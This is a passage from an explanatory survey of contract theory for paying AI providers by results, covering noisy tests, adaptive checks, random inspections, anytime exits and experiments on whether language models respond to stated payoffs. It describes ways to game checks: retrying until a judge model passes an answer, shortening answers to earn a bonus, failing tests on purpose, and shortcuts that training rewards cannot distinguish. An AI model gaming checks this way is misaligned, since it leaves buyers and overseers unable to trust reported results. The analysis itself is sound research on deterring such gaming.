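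| | fails | passes | excellent | largest payment | expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cheaper model | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | | |
| promised model | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | | |
| lowest budget | 0 | $5b$ | $5b$ | $5b$ | $4b$ |
| lowest expected pay | 0 | 0 | $10b$ | $10b$ | $3b$ |

The contract with the lowest expected pay rewards only the score with the highest likelihood ratio, as it did for the agent who could only work or shirk. It saves the buyer $b$ on average but pays the provider only three times in ten.

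The formulas also show when paying for results is impractical. The compressed Llama 3 scored 0.33 percentage points lower than the original on MMLU. To stop a provider from using it, a buyer who paid per correct answer would need to offer a bonus of about $300b$, even though she would lose very little by accepting the compressed model.

### Larger tests are cheaper

Eden Saig, Inbal Talgam-Cohen and Nir Rosenfeld proved a first version of this link in *Delegated Classification* (2023), for a buyer who pays a firm to train a classifier. Their theorem covers two levels of effort and the lowest budget. This setting is useful for studying the effect of a longer test because the firm trains the classifier once, however many examples the buyer uses to check it. Suppose careful training costs $b$ more than careless training and raises the classifier's accuracy from 80% to 90%.

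| test examples | correct answers needed | bonus | expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $10b$ | $9b$ |
| 10 | 9 | $2.8b$ | $2.0b$ |
| 100 | 86 | $1.2b$ | $1.1b$ |

With 100 examples the two kinds of training rarely produce the same score, and the buyer pays little more than the careful training costs.

A buyer of text can get some of this benefit by judging answers in batches. For ten answers at the pass rates of 0.8 and 0.6, the lowest-budget contract pays $19.6b$ if at least eight answers pass. The buyer's expected cost is $13.3b$, compared with $40b$ for ten separate payments, although the provider still bears the extra cost on every answer. Mixing the two models within the batch would not earn the provider more in this example. But if the provider learned each verdict before producing the next answer, it could switch to the cheaper model after the eighth pass without reducing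 its payment.

### When the provider's costs are secret

So far the buyer has known $b$, but outsiders don't usually know what it costs a provider to run its models. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) drops the assumption that they do. The buyer wants the best of $n$ models and knows how often each model gets each score. She doesn't know the models' costs, only that the best one costs at most $b$ more than any other. She therefore wants a cost-robust contract, meaning one that works whatever the true costs are.

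A contract works in every case if it works when every other model is cheaper by the full $b$. The budget must therefore satisfy $B(\mathrm{TP} - \mathrm{FP}) \ge b$ for every alternative model, and the model with the highest false positive rate determines how large it must be. The formulas $b/(1-R)$ and $b/(1-\rho)$ still hold if $\mathrm{FP}$ stands for this highest rate. So the best cost-robust contract is the best test against all the alternatives at once, scaled up by $B$.

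Suppose a large model passes 80% of the time, a medium one 60% and a small one 50%. Compared with the large model, the medium one costs 0.5 less to run and the small one costs 1 less. For the provider to prefer the large model, the bonus for passing must be at least $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$ to rule out the medium model and $1/0.3 = 3.33$ to rule out the small one, so a buyer who knows these costs pays 3.33. A buyer who knows the pass rates, but only that the savings are at most 1, must allow for the medium model saving the full 1, so she pays $1/0.2 = 5$. In general, if the smallest saving is $a$ and the largest is $b$, not knowing the individual savings raises the budget by a factor of at most $b/a$, which is 2 here.

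The provider may also answer some requests with one cheap model and some with another. Saig and colleagues show that the lowest budget is then $b$ divided by the total variation distance between the promised model and the closest blend of the others. If some blend matched the promised model's score distribution exactly, no budget would be enough.

These contracts are easier to explain than the optimal contracts that pay 3.93 for one result and nothing for a better one. If higher scores are always stronger evidence of a more expensive model, the lowest-budget contract pays the full amount for any score at or above a cutoff and nothing below it.

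### What the experiments found

Saig and colleagues computed contracts for Meta's Llama 2 models and their coding versions at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, with the buyer always wanting the largest size. They estimated running costs from the models' electricity use and compared a buyer who knew all these costs with one who knew only the range of costs.

In the coding experiments, automatic tests decided whether each program passed. One benchmark, MBPP, has 974 beginners' problems, and the other, HumanEval, has 164 harder ones. Not knowing the costs raised the bonus by 14.9% on MBPP and 14.7% on HumanEval. The easier problems needed a higher bonus because the largest model's pass rate was closer to those of the other models. The difficulty of the work therefore affects the bonus only through the gap between pass rates.

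The conversation evaluation used MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-part prompts, and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 10. The table gives payments in dollars per million tokens for contracts that never pay less for a higher score. The amounts are rough because they are based on typical electricity prices.

| buyer's goal | costs known: expected pay | costs known: budget | costs unknown: expected pay | costs unknown: budget |
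|---|---|---|---|---|
| lowest expected pay | 4.19 | 10.6 | 4.82 | 12.2 |
| lowest budget | 4.73 | 6.16 | 5.48 | 6.63 |

Saig and colleagues report that not knowing the costs raises the lowest expected pay by 15% and the lowest budget by 1.7%. The 15% matches their table, but the table's budgets rise from 6.16 to 6.63, which is 7.6%, so at least one of the budget numbers must be wrong. Either way, the increase in budget is modest. The lowest-budget contract pays nothing for the worst scores, a base amount for middling ones and extra for the best. The contract with the lowest expected pay rewards only the best scores, which might put off a provider that dislikes risk.

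Llama 2 models and GPT-4 as a judge are now outdated, and later papers use newer models. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) computes contracts for GPT-4o on general questions and for GPT-5 on software repairs. Velasevic and colleagues use Anthropic's Claude models. Both papers take the provider's costs as known, so neither repeats the comparison that produced the 15%.

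Paying on the result of a single noisy test can be expensive. In the newer figures, from a benchmark of 50 software repairs, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 61% of the time and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50%, at costs in the ratio of 27.03 to 8.05. To give the seller a reason to run Opus instead of Sonnet, a bonus for success has to average about 3.9 times the cost of running Opus, counting failed attempts as zero. Fifty tasks are also too few to measure the gap well. If each model tried every task once, the standard error of the 11-point gap would be about 10 points, so the right bonus could easily be half or twice as large.

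### When the provider also chooses how hard to think

A provider that runs the promised model can still save money by having it reason less. *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, from August 2026, treats the model and the number of tokens as two choices hidden from the buyer. The buyer pays a share $\alpha$ of the value of the work, whichever model the provider uses. On questions with right answers, this amounts to a fixed sum per correct answer.

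Accuracy rises with the number of tokens $x$, quickly at first and then more slowly, up to a ceiling $M$ that depends on the model:

$$\text{accuracy} = M\,(1 - e^{-kx}).$$

Here $k$ measures how fast the model gets there, and $c$ is the cost of a token relative to the value of a percentage point of accuracy. The provider adds tokens until the next one costs more than its share of the improvement. The result depends on a single number, the activation threshold $\tau = c/(Mk)$. Below a share of $\tau$, even the first token isn't worth its cost and the provider does nothing. Above it, the provider uses $\tfrac1k\ln(\alpha/\tau)$ tokens and reaches an accuracy of $M(1 - \tau/\alpha)$. The buyer keeps

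$$(1-\alpha)\,M\left(1 - \frac{\tau}{\alpha}\right),$$

which is greatest at $\alpha = \sqrt{\tau}$. This is the same formula as in Carroll's model of an agent with unknown actions, with $M$ as the known reward and $\tau M$ as its cost, so the best share has the same form too. In Carroll's model it describes the worst case, and here it describes what the provider actually does.

With two models, a rising share can make the provider switch from the cheaper model to the more expensive one. The paper calls the share at which it switches $\theta$. In one example, the provider answers competition mathematics problems with Meta's Llama 3.2 model in either its 1-billion or 3-billion-parameter version, and the larger model costs four times as much per token. The small model has a ceiling of 50% and the large one 82%. If the buyer could see which model ran, she would demand the large one and pay a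 share of $\sqrt\tau \approx 0.23$, which would leave her 49 points out of 100. But at 0.23 the provider prefers the small model. It switches only at $\theta \approx 0.37$, where the buyer keeps about 45 points. She can keep at most 37 points with the small model, so she pays the higher share. When the provider switches, it cuts its tokens from about 700 to about 590 per question, so a buyer who watched the token count would see it fall even as the answers improved.

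Sometimes a more expensive model reaches a good answer with so few tokens that its activation threshold is lower than the cheaper model's. The provider then uses the more expensive model at every share and never runs the cheaper one. Reasoning models use hundreds of tokens before they get any questions right, which delays the switch and can prevent it.

The researchers fitted these curves to six small open models. They then trained a bandit algorithm to act as the provider. For each randomly drawn share, the algorithm chose a model and one of 21 token budgets. The researchers compared the share at which it switched with the share given by the formula. The table shows the six pairings on mathematics problems.

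| cheaper and dearer model | cost ratio per token | predicted switch | learned switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, Llama 3B | 4 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, DeepSeek 7B | 1.5 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Gemma E2B, Gemma E4B | 1.2 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Llama 1B, Gemma E4B | 2 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Llama 1B, DeepSeek 1.5B | 1.5 | 1.33 | always the cheaper |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, Gemma E4B | 1.5 | none | always the dearer |

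In the fifth row, the provider would have to be paid more than the whole value of the work to switch, so it never does. Eight pairings on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice exam, gave similar results, with learned switches within about 16% of the predictions.

This supports the formula but gives little evidence about real providers. The researchers chose the more expensive model's cost in each pairing, mostly so that a switch would occur. In the mathematics experiments, the larger Gemma model costs 0.006, 0.0075 or 0.01 per token, depending on which model it is paired with. Both sides also know the provider's costs and the value of the work, and checking the answers is free.

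### Where such contracts could fail

All these contracts protect the buyer only against the actions she has thought of. A provider with its own copy of her check can run the cheaper model and try once more if the first answer fails. With a pass rate of 0.6 and independent attempts, it passes 84% of the time, more often than a single run of the promised model. Under the bonus of $5b$, this earns the provider more than running the promised model once, as long as the promised model costs more than a third more to run. If the check is a thorough set of software tests, this does the buyer little harm, since she still gets working programs. But if the check is another language model's opinion, she is paying for answers selected to pass that model's judgment.

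The buyer's own prompts may also differ from the benchmark's, and Saig and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks don't reflect the variety of real requests. If the two models' pass rates differ by 15 points in use instead of 20, a bonus of $5b$ raises the provider's expected pay by only $0.75b$ when it runs the better model, so it switches to the cheaper one. To be safe, the buyer can offer a bonus of $6.7b$, which would cover a gap of 15 points and cost her about a third more.

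The provider also sees each prompt before choosing a model, while the contract depends only on averages. Suppose half the prompts are easy and both models always pass on them, while on the other half the promised model passes 60% of the time and the cheaper one 20%. The average pass rates are still 0.8 and 0.6. Under the bonus of $5b$, the provider sends the easy prompts to the cheaper model and the hard ones to the promised model, and the pass rate stays at 0.8. The buyer gets the promised model on only half the prompts, but she loses nothing that her check can measure. For medical summaries, she may want the better model mainly for qualities the check can't measure.

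The biggest obstacle may be that few buyers can propose a contract. In the standard model the principal writes the terms, but Artola Velasco and colleagues point out that AI providers set their prices unilaterally. Velasevic and colleagues assume that the client has enough bargaining power or can join forces with others. Saig, Garbuz and their co-authors have in mind a large healthcare organisation that can negotiate its own scheme, and they also suggest that a provider might offer payment by results to win customers. Such a provider would have to trust the buyer's test results, even though the buyer could pay less by under-reporting passes. It would also have to decide who pays for the checking and what happens if the buyer leaves early.

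## What changes when checking is costly or the buyer can leave at any time?

The contracts for noisy tests are designed for cases where each check is free and the buyer judges an agreed number of answers. But a good check can cost far more than the answer. A person might charge 30 cents to compare two answers, about sixty times the cost of producing one with GPT-4o. Buyers can also cancel most AI services at any time, so neither side knows how many answers there will be.

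### A second check only when it matters

In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, Saig and colleagues let the buyer start with a free, rough signal, such as the length of an answer. She announces in advance which signals will lead her to buy a better check, and what she will pay the provider in each case. Let $q^0_{ik}$ be the probability that model $i$ produces signal $k$, and $q^k_{ij}$ the probability that the better check then gives result $j$. If $p_k$ is 1 when she buys the check after signal $k$ and 0 when she doesn't, the provider's expected payment is

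$$P_i = \sum_k q^0_{ik}\Bigl[(1-p_k)\,s_k + p_k\sum_j q^k_{ij}\,t_{kj}\Bigr],$$

where $s_k$ is the payment without the check and $t_{kj}$ the payment after it. The buyer also bears the cost $d_k$ of each check she buys.

Suppose again that the promised model passes a free check 80% of the time, a cheaper model passes it 60% of the time, and the promised model costs $b$ more to run. Paying for a single pass costs the buyer $4b$ on average. A second, independent check has the same pass rates and costs her $b$. The promised model passes both checks 64% of the time and the cheaper model 36%, so a bonus of $3.57b$ for two passes is enough to make the provider run the promised model, and its expected cost is $2.29b$. If she always bought the second check, her total would be $3.29b$. But the provider gets nothing after a first failure, so she buys the second check only after a pass, and her total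 falls to $3.09b$. Using both checks costs her less than using only the free one as long as the second costs less than about $2.1b$.

Once the buyer has chosen which signals to follow up, she can find the payments with a linear program. With $\ell$ signals, there are $2^\ell$ possible sets to follow up. But if the provider has $n$ models, some optimal contract pays for at most $n-1$ results, and a check that can't lead to a payment isn't worth buying. She therefore needs to consider only plans that follow up at most $n-1$ signals. With three models and 100 signals, there are 5,051 such plans.

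The problem is also easy when the two checks are independent, higher scores are always stronger evidence of a more expensive model, and the buyer wants the most expensive one. In that case, some optimal contract pays for just one combination of signal and result. In general, though, even getting within a constant factor of the best contract is NP-hard. In the proof, the provider has one possible shortcut for each link in a network, and the free signal is a random point in that network. Checking at that point reveals any shortcut taken on its links. The buyer therefore has to be ready to check at least one end of every link, and finding the cheapest way to do so is the vertex cover problem, which is known to be hard.

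### What the measurements show

Saig and colleagues computed such a contract from 805 prompts in AlpacaEval, a public benchmark. The provider chooses between GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4o. The free signal is whether an answer is longer than 250 characters. The costly check, priced at the rate of a human judge, compares the answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. They assume that an answer that wins this comparison is worth $2 to the buyer.

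The best contract checks only the short answers. It pays 47 cents for a short answer that wins and 3 cents for any long one. The buyer gets GPT-4o, whose answers are worth $1.08, and spends about 8 cents on payments and checks, so she keeps $1.00 on average. That is 14% more than under the best non-adaptive contract, which can't check selectively and leaves her accepting GPT-4o Mini, whose answers are worth about $0.88.

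When Saig and colleagues resampled the prompts, the adaptive contract did strictly better in about 90% of the samples, by 1.5% to 21%. A larger worry is that the provider can change the length of its answers. A short answer from GPT-4o earns about 22 cents on average and a long one 3 cents, so the provider would gain by shortening its answers even if the shorter answers won only one comparison in ten. Saig and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could game a signal like this one.

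In a second case, the buyer wants GPT-5 to repair software. She runs two tests on randomly chosen repairs and can then run eight more. Saig and colleagues found that, as tests become more expensive, the best contract changes from having her run the extra tests after two passes, to running them after two failures, to not running them at all. Their success rates and costs imply the payments below, in units where running GPT-5 costs 140.

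| extra tests | the provider earns a bonus if | chance of extra tests | average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| after two passes | all ten tests pass | 42% | 217 |
| after two failures | the first two fail and the next eight pass | 12% | 379 |
| never | the first two pass | 0 | 797 |

The middle contract saves on testing because two failures are rarer than two passes. But it pays a bonus of about 97,000 roughly one time in 256, and the provider could earn it far more often by failing the first two tests on purpose. The optimal contract that paid nothing for a result worth 5.2 had the same weakness.

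### Inspecting at random

Checking can cost as much as the work gains. Suppose good work costs the provider 1 and is worth 2 to the buyer, while bad work is free and worthless, and the buyer must pay 1 for a check to tell them apart. If she covers the provider's cost and pays for the check, good work leaves her $2 - 1 - 1 = 0$, the same as unchecked bad work.

If the buyer can check at random, this cost almost disappears. She could check one time in a hundred and pay 100 if the check finds good work. The provider still expects to receive 1, and she keeps 0.99. A rarer check with a larger payment would always leave her slightly more, so there is no best contract.

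Saig and colleagues consider two restrictions that rule this out. Under the first, the buyer can't commit to a probability of checking, so the provider believes in random checks only if checking and not checking cost the buyer the same. Under the second, a check can only lower the payment. Random checks can still help under either restriction, but in the one example they give, the buyer's cost falls only from 6.6 to about 6.3 or 6.4.

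The buyer in these contracts inspects the results. In *Contracts with Inspections* (Ezra, Leonardi and Russo, 2024), the buyer can instead inspect the agent's action, as a shop owner does when she sends someone to watch the sales staff. The buyer suggests an action, promises the agent a share of the reward for success, and may withhold that share only if she catches the agent taking a different action.

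In one example, success is worth 1. The agent can idle and succeed 10% of the time, make a moderate effort at a cost of 0.1 and succeed half the time, or work hard at a cost of 0.35 and always succeed. Checking whether the agent worked hard costs the principal 0.1.

| inspection | agent's share | principal keeps |
|---|---|---|
| never | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| always | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| one time in three | 0.375 | 0.59 |

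Without inspection, the buyer has to make hard work as attractive to the agent as moderate effort, which takes a share of 0.5. If she always inspects, she only has to cover his cost. The last row shows the best she can do by checking this one action at random. Ezra and colleagues report 0.61 for this case, using a share of 0.35 and inspections three times in seven. But at that share, hard work earns the agent nothing on average and idling earns him about 0.02, so he would idle.

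With $n$ actions, random inspection can earn the principal up to the order of $n$ times as much as the best fixed plan. The best fixed plan is easy to find because the principal only has to consider a few shares, namely the one that just covers the agent's cost and those that make him indifferent between the suggested action and another. The best random plan is also easy to find if inspection costs are submodular, for example because one monitoring program covers several actions. For XOS costs, finding it can take exponentially many queries. *Contract Design Beyond Hidden-Actions* (Ezra, Leonardi and Russo, 2026) also shows that for subadditive costs, no efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the optimum.

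According to *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (2023), by Fallah and Jordan, Jost's 1991 model of random monitoring leads to a contract in which the principal either inspects or pays the agent what the inspection would have cost. Since skipping the inspection saves her nothing, the agent can believe that she will sometimes inspect. Fallah and Jordan study inspections that can distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones, but not one safe action from another.

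The principal can also look at the work partway through. *The Power of Information for Intermediate States in Contract Design* (Zhang and Fang, 2026) compares contracts that pay for intermediate results with contracts that let the principal stop the job after a bad intermediate result, and finds that both can beat standard contracts.

### Two contracts that break when the buyer leaves

The right to stop helps a principal who writes it into the contract. But a buyer of AI services usually doesn't disclose her reasons for leaving, and Velasevic and colleagues show that this can make two sensible contracts fail. Their example uses the two models from the 50 software repairs. The buyer wants Claude Opus 4.1, which has a pass rate of 61%, but the provider could run Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a pass rate of 50%. The costs of $27.03 and $8.05 per task are the API charges for the whole benchmark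 divided by 50.

Suppose a buyer who needs only one problem solved pays a bonus for each success and leaves after the first. The provider gets one bonus with either model. Opus needs 1.64 attempts on average, which cost about $44, while Sonnet needs two, which cost about $16, so the provider prefers Sonnet however large the bonus is. Opus would be worthwhile only if an attempt cost at most 1.22 times as much as one with Sonnet, the ratio of their pass rates, but it costs 3.36 times as much.

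Suppose the buyer pays only if every task has passed. For a fixed number of tasks, this contract has the lowest expected payment, because an unbroken run of passes is the best evidence for the better model. But if she leaves at the first failure, the run always ends in a failure, so she never pays. The provider loses about $69 with Opus and $16 with Sonnet.

The problem remains even if the number of tasks is limited. Suppose the promised model passes three quarters of the time and costs 1 a task, the cheaper one passes a quarter of the time and costs nothing, and there are at most two tasks. The buyer pays 2 for one pass out of one, 4 for two out of two, and nothing otherwise. If the provider knows the number of tasks in advance, these payments give it no reason to switch to the cheaper model. But if the buyer leaves when the first task passes and stays for the second when it fails, the provider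 earns 0.25 on average with the promised model and 0.5 with the cheaper one.

### One rule for every exit

Velasevic and colleagues look for a contract that makes the promised model the seller's better choice, however the buyer decides when to leave. The contract uses a running score $M$, which is the probability of the record so far under the cheaper model divided by its probability under the promised one. The score starts at 1. If the promised model is Opus and the cheaper one is Sonnet, each pass multiplies the score by $0.50/0.61 = 0.82$ and each failure by $0.50/0.39 = 1.28$.

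Their theorem is that the contract with the smallest budget pays a fixed sum $B$ if $M$ is at most 1 when the buyer leaves, and nothing otherwise. For Opus and Sonnet, this means that the provider gets $B$ if at least about 56% of the tasks have passed. The budget is

$$B = \sup_{\tau}\ \frac{\text{extra cost of the promised model until the buyer leaves under rule } \tau}{\text{total variation distance between the two models' records under rule } \tau},$$

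where $\tau$ ranges over every exit rule the buyer might use, and a negative extra cost counts as zero. For a single fixed end date, this is the lowest-budget formula for a fixed number of answers.

The proof starts with a fixed exit rule. As with a fixed number of answers, the expected payment for using the promised model can exceed that for using the cheaper one by at most $B$ times the total variation distance, so $B$ can't be smaller than the ratio. A contract reaches this maximum difference by paying $B$ for exactly the records that are more likely under the promised model. Which model makes a record more likely doesn't depend on why the buyer stopped there, so the same list of paid records is best for every exit rule.

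The formula gives these budgets for Opus and Sonnet:

| most tasks allowed | service always runs to the end | buyer can leave at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $173 | $173 |
| 2 | $311 | $311 |
| 3 | $351 | $394 |

With three tasks, the exit rule that raises the required budget to $394 is to leave after one pass and one failure, and otherwise to stay to the end. After one pass and one failure, $M$ is 1.05, so the record gives almost no evidence about which model ran. After two passes or two failures, the third task can't change whether the provider gets paid, but it still costs the provider more with Opus. Velasevic and colleagues found the same pattern in a ten-task example.

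Checking every exit rule is impractical for longer services, because there are 25 rules for three tasks and about 210 billion for six. The researchers use dynamic programming instead. They pick a trial value of $B$ and work backward from the full-length records. For each shorter record, they compare what the provider would gain from the cheaper model if the buyer left now with what it would gain on average if she stayed, and keep the larger number. The number they reach at the start is the most the provider could gain by cheating. If it is positive, $B$ is too low, and a binary search finds the smallest value that works. Only the numbers of passes and failures matter, so 25 tasks require 324 comparisons per trial value.

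The contract still needs a limit on how long the service can run. The saving from the cheaper model grows with every task, while the total variation distance can never exceed 1, so without a limit no finite budget is enough. The buyer also owes the same sum $B$ however early they leave. With a limit of 25 tasks, $B$ has to be at least about $1,130, and a buyer who left after one successful repair would owe all of it. The researchers assume payment at the end for simplicity and suggest that discounts and refunds could produce monthly or per-use payments.

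### Protecting an honest provider

A buyer can also leave early to avoid paying. Suppose there are at most three tasks and she leaves as soon as $M$ rises above 1. An honest provider that runs Opus on every task then gets nothing 63% of the time. It still earns more on average than it would with Sonnet, because $B$ is large, but few firms would want to go unpaid that often.

The obvious remedy is to raise the cutoff, so that the provider loses its pay only if $M$ exceeds some number $K$. $M$ behaves like the fortune of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that the provider is cheating. If the provider is honest, the bets are fair. For Opus and Sonnet, the fortune after one task averages $0.61 \cdot 0.82 + 0.39 \cdot 1.28 = 1$. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who makes fair bets and can't go into debt has at most a $1/K$ chance of ever reaching $K$ dollars. Statisticians call a score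 like $M$ an e-process if it is never negative and averages at most 1 at any stopping time when the claim under test is true. With a cutoff of 20, an honest provider would lose its pay at most 5% of the time, whatever made the buyer leave.

Protecting the provider raises the buyer's budget, and a cutoff of 20 isn't possible here. One failure increases $M$ only to 1.28. With any cutoff above that, a buyer who leaves after one task pays whether it passed or failed, so the provider would run Sonnet. The cutoff therefore has to stay below 1.28, where Ville's inequality guarantees only that an honest provider loses its pay at most about 78% of the time. A stronger guarantee requires strong evidence to be possible after even the shortest stay. The model allows this because one step can be a month of work instead of one task.

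### When the buyer knows only the promised service level

To compute $M$, the buyer has to know both models' pass rates. If the provider promises a service level instead, such as passing 61% of tasks, she can keep a score $E$ that needs only that number. Before each task she chooses a stake $\lambda$. Afterwards she multiplies $E$ by

$$1 + \lambda\,(0.61 - s),$$

where $s$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. As long as the provider keeps its promise, $E$ doesn't grow on average, and Ville's inequality protects it as before. With a stake of 0.46, a pass multiplies $E$ by 0.82 and a failure by 1.28, so $E$ is the same as $M$. With other stakes the buyer needs a larger budget, but Velasevic and colleagues find that stakes near the right one cost her little more.

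The buyer can score the record without knowing the cheaper model, but she still needs both models' pass rates and costs to find the smallest $B$ that works.

### How far the calibration reaches

Each contract is designed to deter the provider from using one particular cheaper model, but a real provider can choose among many. Velasevic and colleagues tested a contract designed to get Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of Sonnet 3.7, with both models reasoning at a high setting, and it also deterred the use of every other Claude model on the leaderboard. This isn't guaranteed. In a synthetic example, a contract that deterred one model failed to deter some that were both less accurate and more expensive. That can't happen with a fixed number of pass-or-fail tasks, but here the choice of model also affects when the buyer leaves.

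The calibration covers older models, and the budgets depend heavily on the gap between their pass rates, which 50 tasks are too few to measure well. The tasks come from a coding benchmark that Epoch AI rated as flawed in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). In an earlier OpenAI audit of 138 problems that models often failed, at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. The costs are API charges, which a reseller pays but which are probably higher than what a model's own developer spends. Nobody has yet offered these contracts to a provider, so the results are calculations of what a provider should prefer.

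The theorem also covers the most damaging exit rule, although most buyers leave for ordinary reasons, such as the end of a project. A buyer who could commit to an end date would need a smaller budget. Large companies often sign long agreements, so they may not need an anytime contract. Pay-as-you-go customers do need one, but they are the least able to set the terms.

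## Do AI agents respond to contracts as the theory assumes?

In contracts for AI services, the agent is the company that runs the model. A business that gives work to an AI agent might want to give the incentive to the model itself, but it is much less clear what would count as paying a model.

### Two kinds of agent

A company fits the theory well. It pays for hardware and electricity, keeps whatever it saves, and can refuse an offer. The buyer can't see which model it chooses, so the results on noisy tests and on buyers who leave apply directly. Limited liability is the least realistic assumption for a company, and a buyer who could demand damages might get good work for less.

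*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) distinguishes this case from one in which the language model is the agent. A model has no bank account, so its compensation has to take another form. It can be a reward signal that adjusts the model during training, a statement in its instructions about what it will earn, or a resource such as more tokens or access to a tool.

Rewards in training cost the trainer nothing, and she can multiply them all by a thousand or make some of them negative. This makes much of the theory irrelevant, including the search for the cheapest payments and the bounds on how much a principal gives up by paying a fixed share. But Hermalin and Katz's result about which actions a contract can induce still matters. If a shortcut produces every measured result exactly as often as honest work does, and is easier for the model, no reward for those results will make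 the model prefer honest work.

The response to a reward may also be smoother than in the basic model, where the agent switches completely as soon as another action becomes slightly better. *Reward Shaping* assumes entropy regularisation, which means that the model gives up some reward to keep its choices varied. In the standard version of this idea, the model takes an action with reward $r_i$ with probability proportional to $e^{r_i/\tau}$, where a larger $\tau$ means more variety. (The multiplicative weights learner has the same formula, with running totals in place of rewards.)

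When $\tau$ is 1, the model does careful work half the time if careful work and a shortcut earn the same reward, 73% of the time if careful work earns 1 more, and 95% of the time if it earns 3 more. So the convention that an indifferent agent does what the principal wants no longer holds, and she needs to reward careful work clearly more than the shortcut. In training, she can do this without paying more.

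If a payoff exists only in a model's instructions, the model loses nothing by ignoring it. The payoff affects its behavior only if training has made the model act on stated payoffs, which researchers can test.

### Models that read their payoffs

*Of Models and Tin Men* (Phelps and Ranson, 2023) reports an early experiment on conflicts between a model and the people it serves. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as a shopping assistant representing both a customer and a company. In one scenario, the customer wanted an electric car, the instructions committed the model to the profits of the oil company Shell, and the model chose between a Tesla and a petrol Porsche. In the other, the customer preferred a Nazi propaganda film to a romantic comedy, and the company was OpenAI. The researchers varied who would see the model's explanation and collected 960 choices.

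The models consistently refused the customer's request for the propaganda film. In the car scenario they sometimes overrode the customer, and who would see the explanation affected GPT-3.5 more than GPT-4. But the experiment did not test contracts, because both sides of each conflict came from training and instructions, and Phelps and Ranson did not vary what the model would earn. They thought models might respond to incentives, and left the question for later work.

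Later results depend on the model. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o cooperated too much in standard economic games and reacted little to incentives, while o3-mini, a reasoning model, came closer to maximising its payoff, though both models are now old.

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested newer language models with a text game based on Holmström's team problem. Two agents each choose an option in their own case. One option in each case is secretly unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. To find out, that agent must pay a query cost and give up a small job that would earn it 0.35. It can then post a warning for its teammate. Each agent also earns 0.15 for a correct choice in its own case, and 0.50 if both choose correctly.

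With a query cost of 0.10, an agent whose teammate queries earns $0.15 + 0.50 - 0.10 = 0.55$ by querying too, slightly more than the $0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50$ it would earn by doing the small job. But if its teammate doesn't query and the unsafe option looks best, it loses 0.10 by querying and earns 0.35 by doing the small job. Both agents querying is therefore an equilibrium, and so is neither querying, as with the two workers who each wait for the other to start.

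GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in every episode, Claude Opus 4.8 in 78%, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 in 22%, and Claude Fable 5 in none. The best of fourteen open-weight models succeeded in 27%, and random valid choices succeeded in 12%. These success rates reflect both incentives and skill, since an agent can fail by passing on the wrong warning or by ignoring a correct one.

A second experiment isolates the incentive. Malenfant scripted the teammate so that a query always leads to team success and the small job always prevents it. Team success is now worth 1 in total, and the model under test gets a share $\alpha$ of it. If the query costs $k$, the model gains by querying when

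$$\alpha - k \ \ge\ 0.35, \quad\text{or}\quad \alpha \ \ge\ 0.35 + k.$$

If a query costs 0.10, a model with a share of 0.40 would keep 0.30 by querying, which is less than the 0.35 from the small job. Its teammate would gain 0.60 from the query, so if the model takes the small job, the team loses far more than the model gains.

Malenfant varied the share at nine query costs, which gave 3,015 decisions per model. The table shows how often three of the models queried when a query would lose them 0.05, break even, or gain them 0.05.

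| model | loses 0.05 | breaks even | gains 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra (NVIDIA) | 0% | 3% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 100% | 100% |

Sol began to query in more than half of its decisions at a share that differed from the formula by 0.013 on average. Sol and Nemotron therefore respond to a stated contract almost exactly as the theory assumes. This makes them predictable, but they also follow a badly set contract just as closely. When the share was 0.05 too low, Sol never helped.

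Fable and Muse queried more than half the time at every share in the experiment. When querying would lower its payoff, Fable still queried 98% of the time and Opus 46%. Since Opus queried only 15% of the time when the loss was 0.05, it must have queried more often when the loss was larger, which no payoff-maximising agent would do. Both models answered every question about the payoffs correctly, so misunderstanding doesn't explain this. In some of their written explanations, they acknowledged the loss and gave priority to keeping the teammate away from the unsafe option.

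Fable did not show the same generosity in the full game, where it queried 56% of the time when queries were free and 6% when they cost 0.15. A principal who saw only one of the two experiments would have badly misjudged Fable's behavior in the other.

### Measuring how strongly an agent responds

An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity for each percent of change in another. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, proposes to measure one for every term of an AI agent's contract. The agent's owner would change one term on randomly chosen tasks, keep the others fixed, and compute

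$$\varepsilon = \frac{\Delta \mathrm{ROI}/\mathrm{ROI}}{\Delta \ell/\ell},$$

where $\ell$ is the term she changes, such as the size of a bonus, and ROI is the value of the successfully completed tasks divided by the cost of the resources they used. If a 10% larger bonus raised this return by 5%, the elasticity would be 0.5. An elasticity of zero would mean that the bonus is decoration.

The formula measures the owner's return, which can change even if the agent's response to incentives does not. An agent built on a larger model solves harder tasks even if it tries no harder. To measure how the agent responds to pay, the owner would have to vary only its reward for good results and keep its abilities fixed.

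Su includes this measure in a larger design for assistants that work for one owner over months. The assistant would earn token budgets and permissions through verified results, starting with permission to read files and ending with permission to spend money if the owner approves each payment. Random audits would check the assistant's claims.

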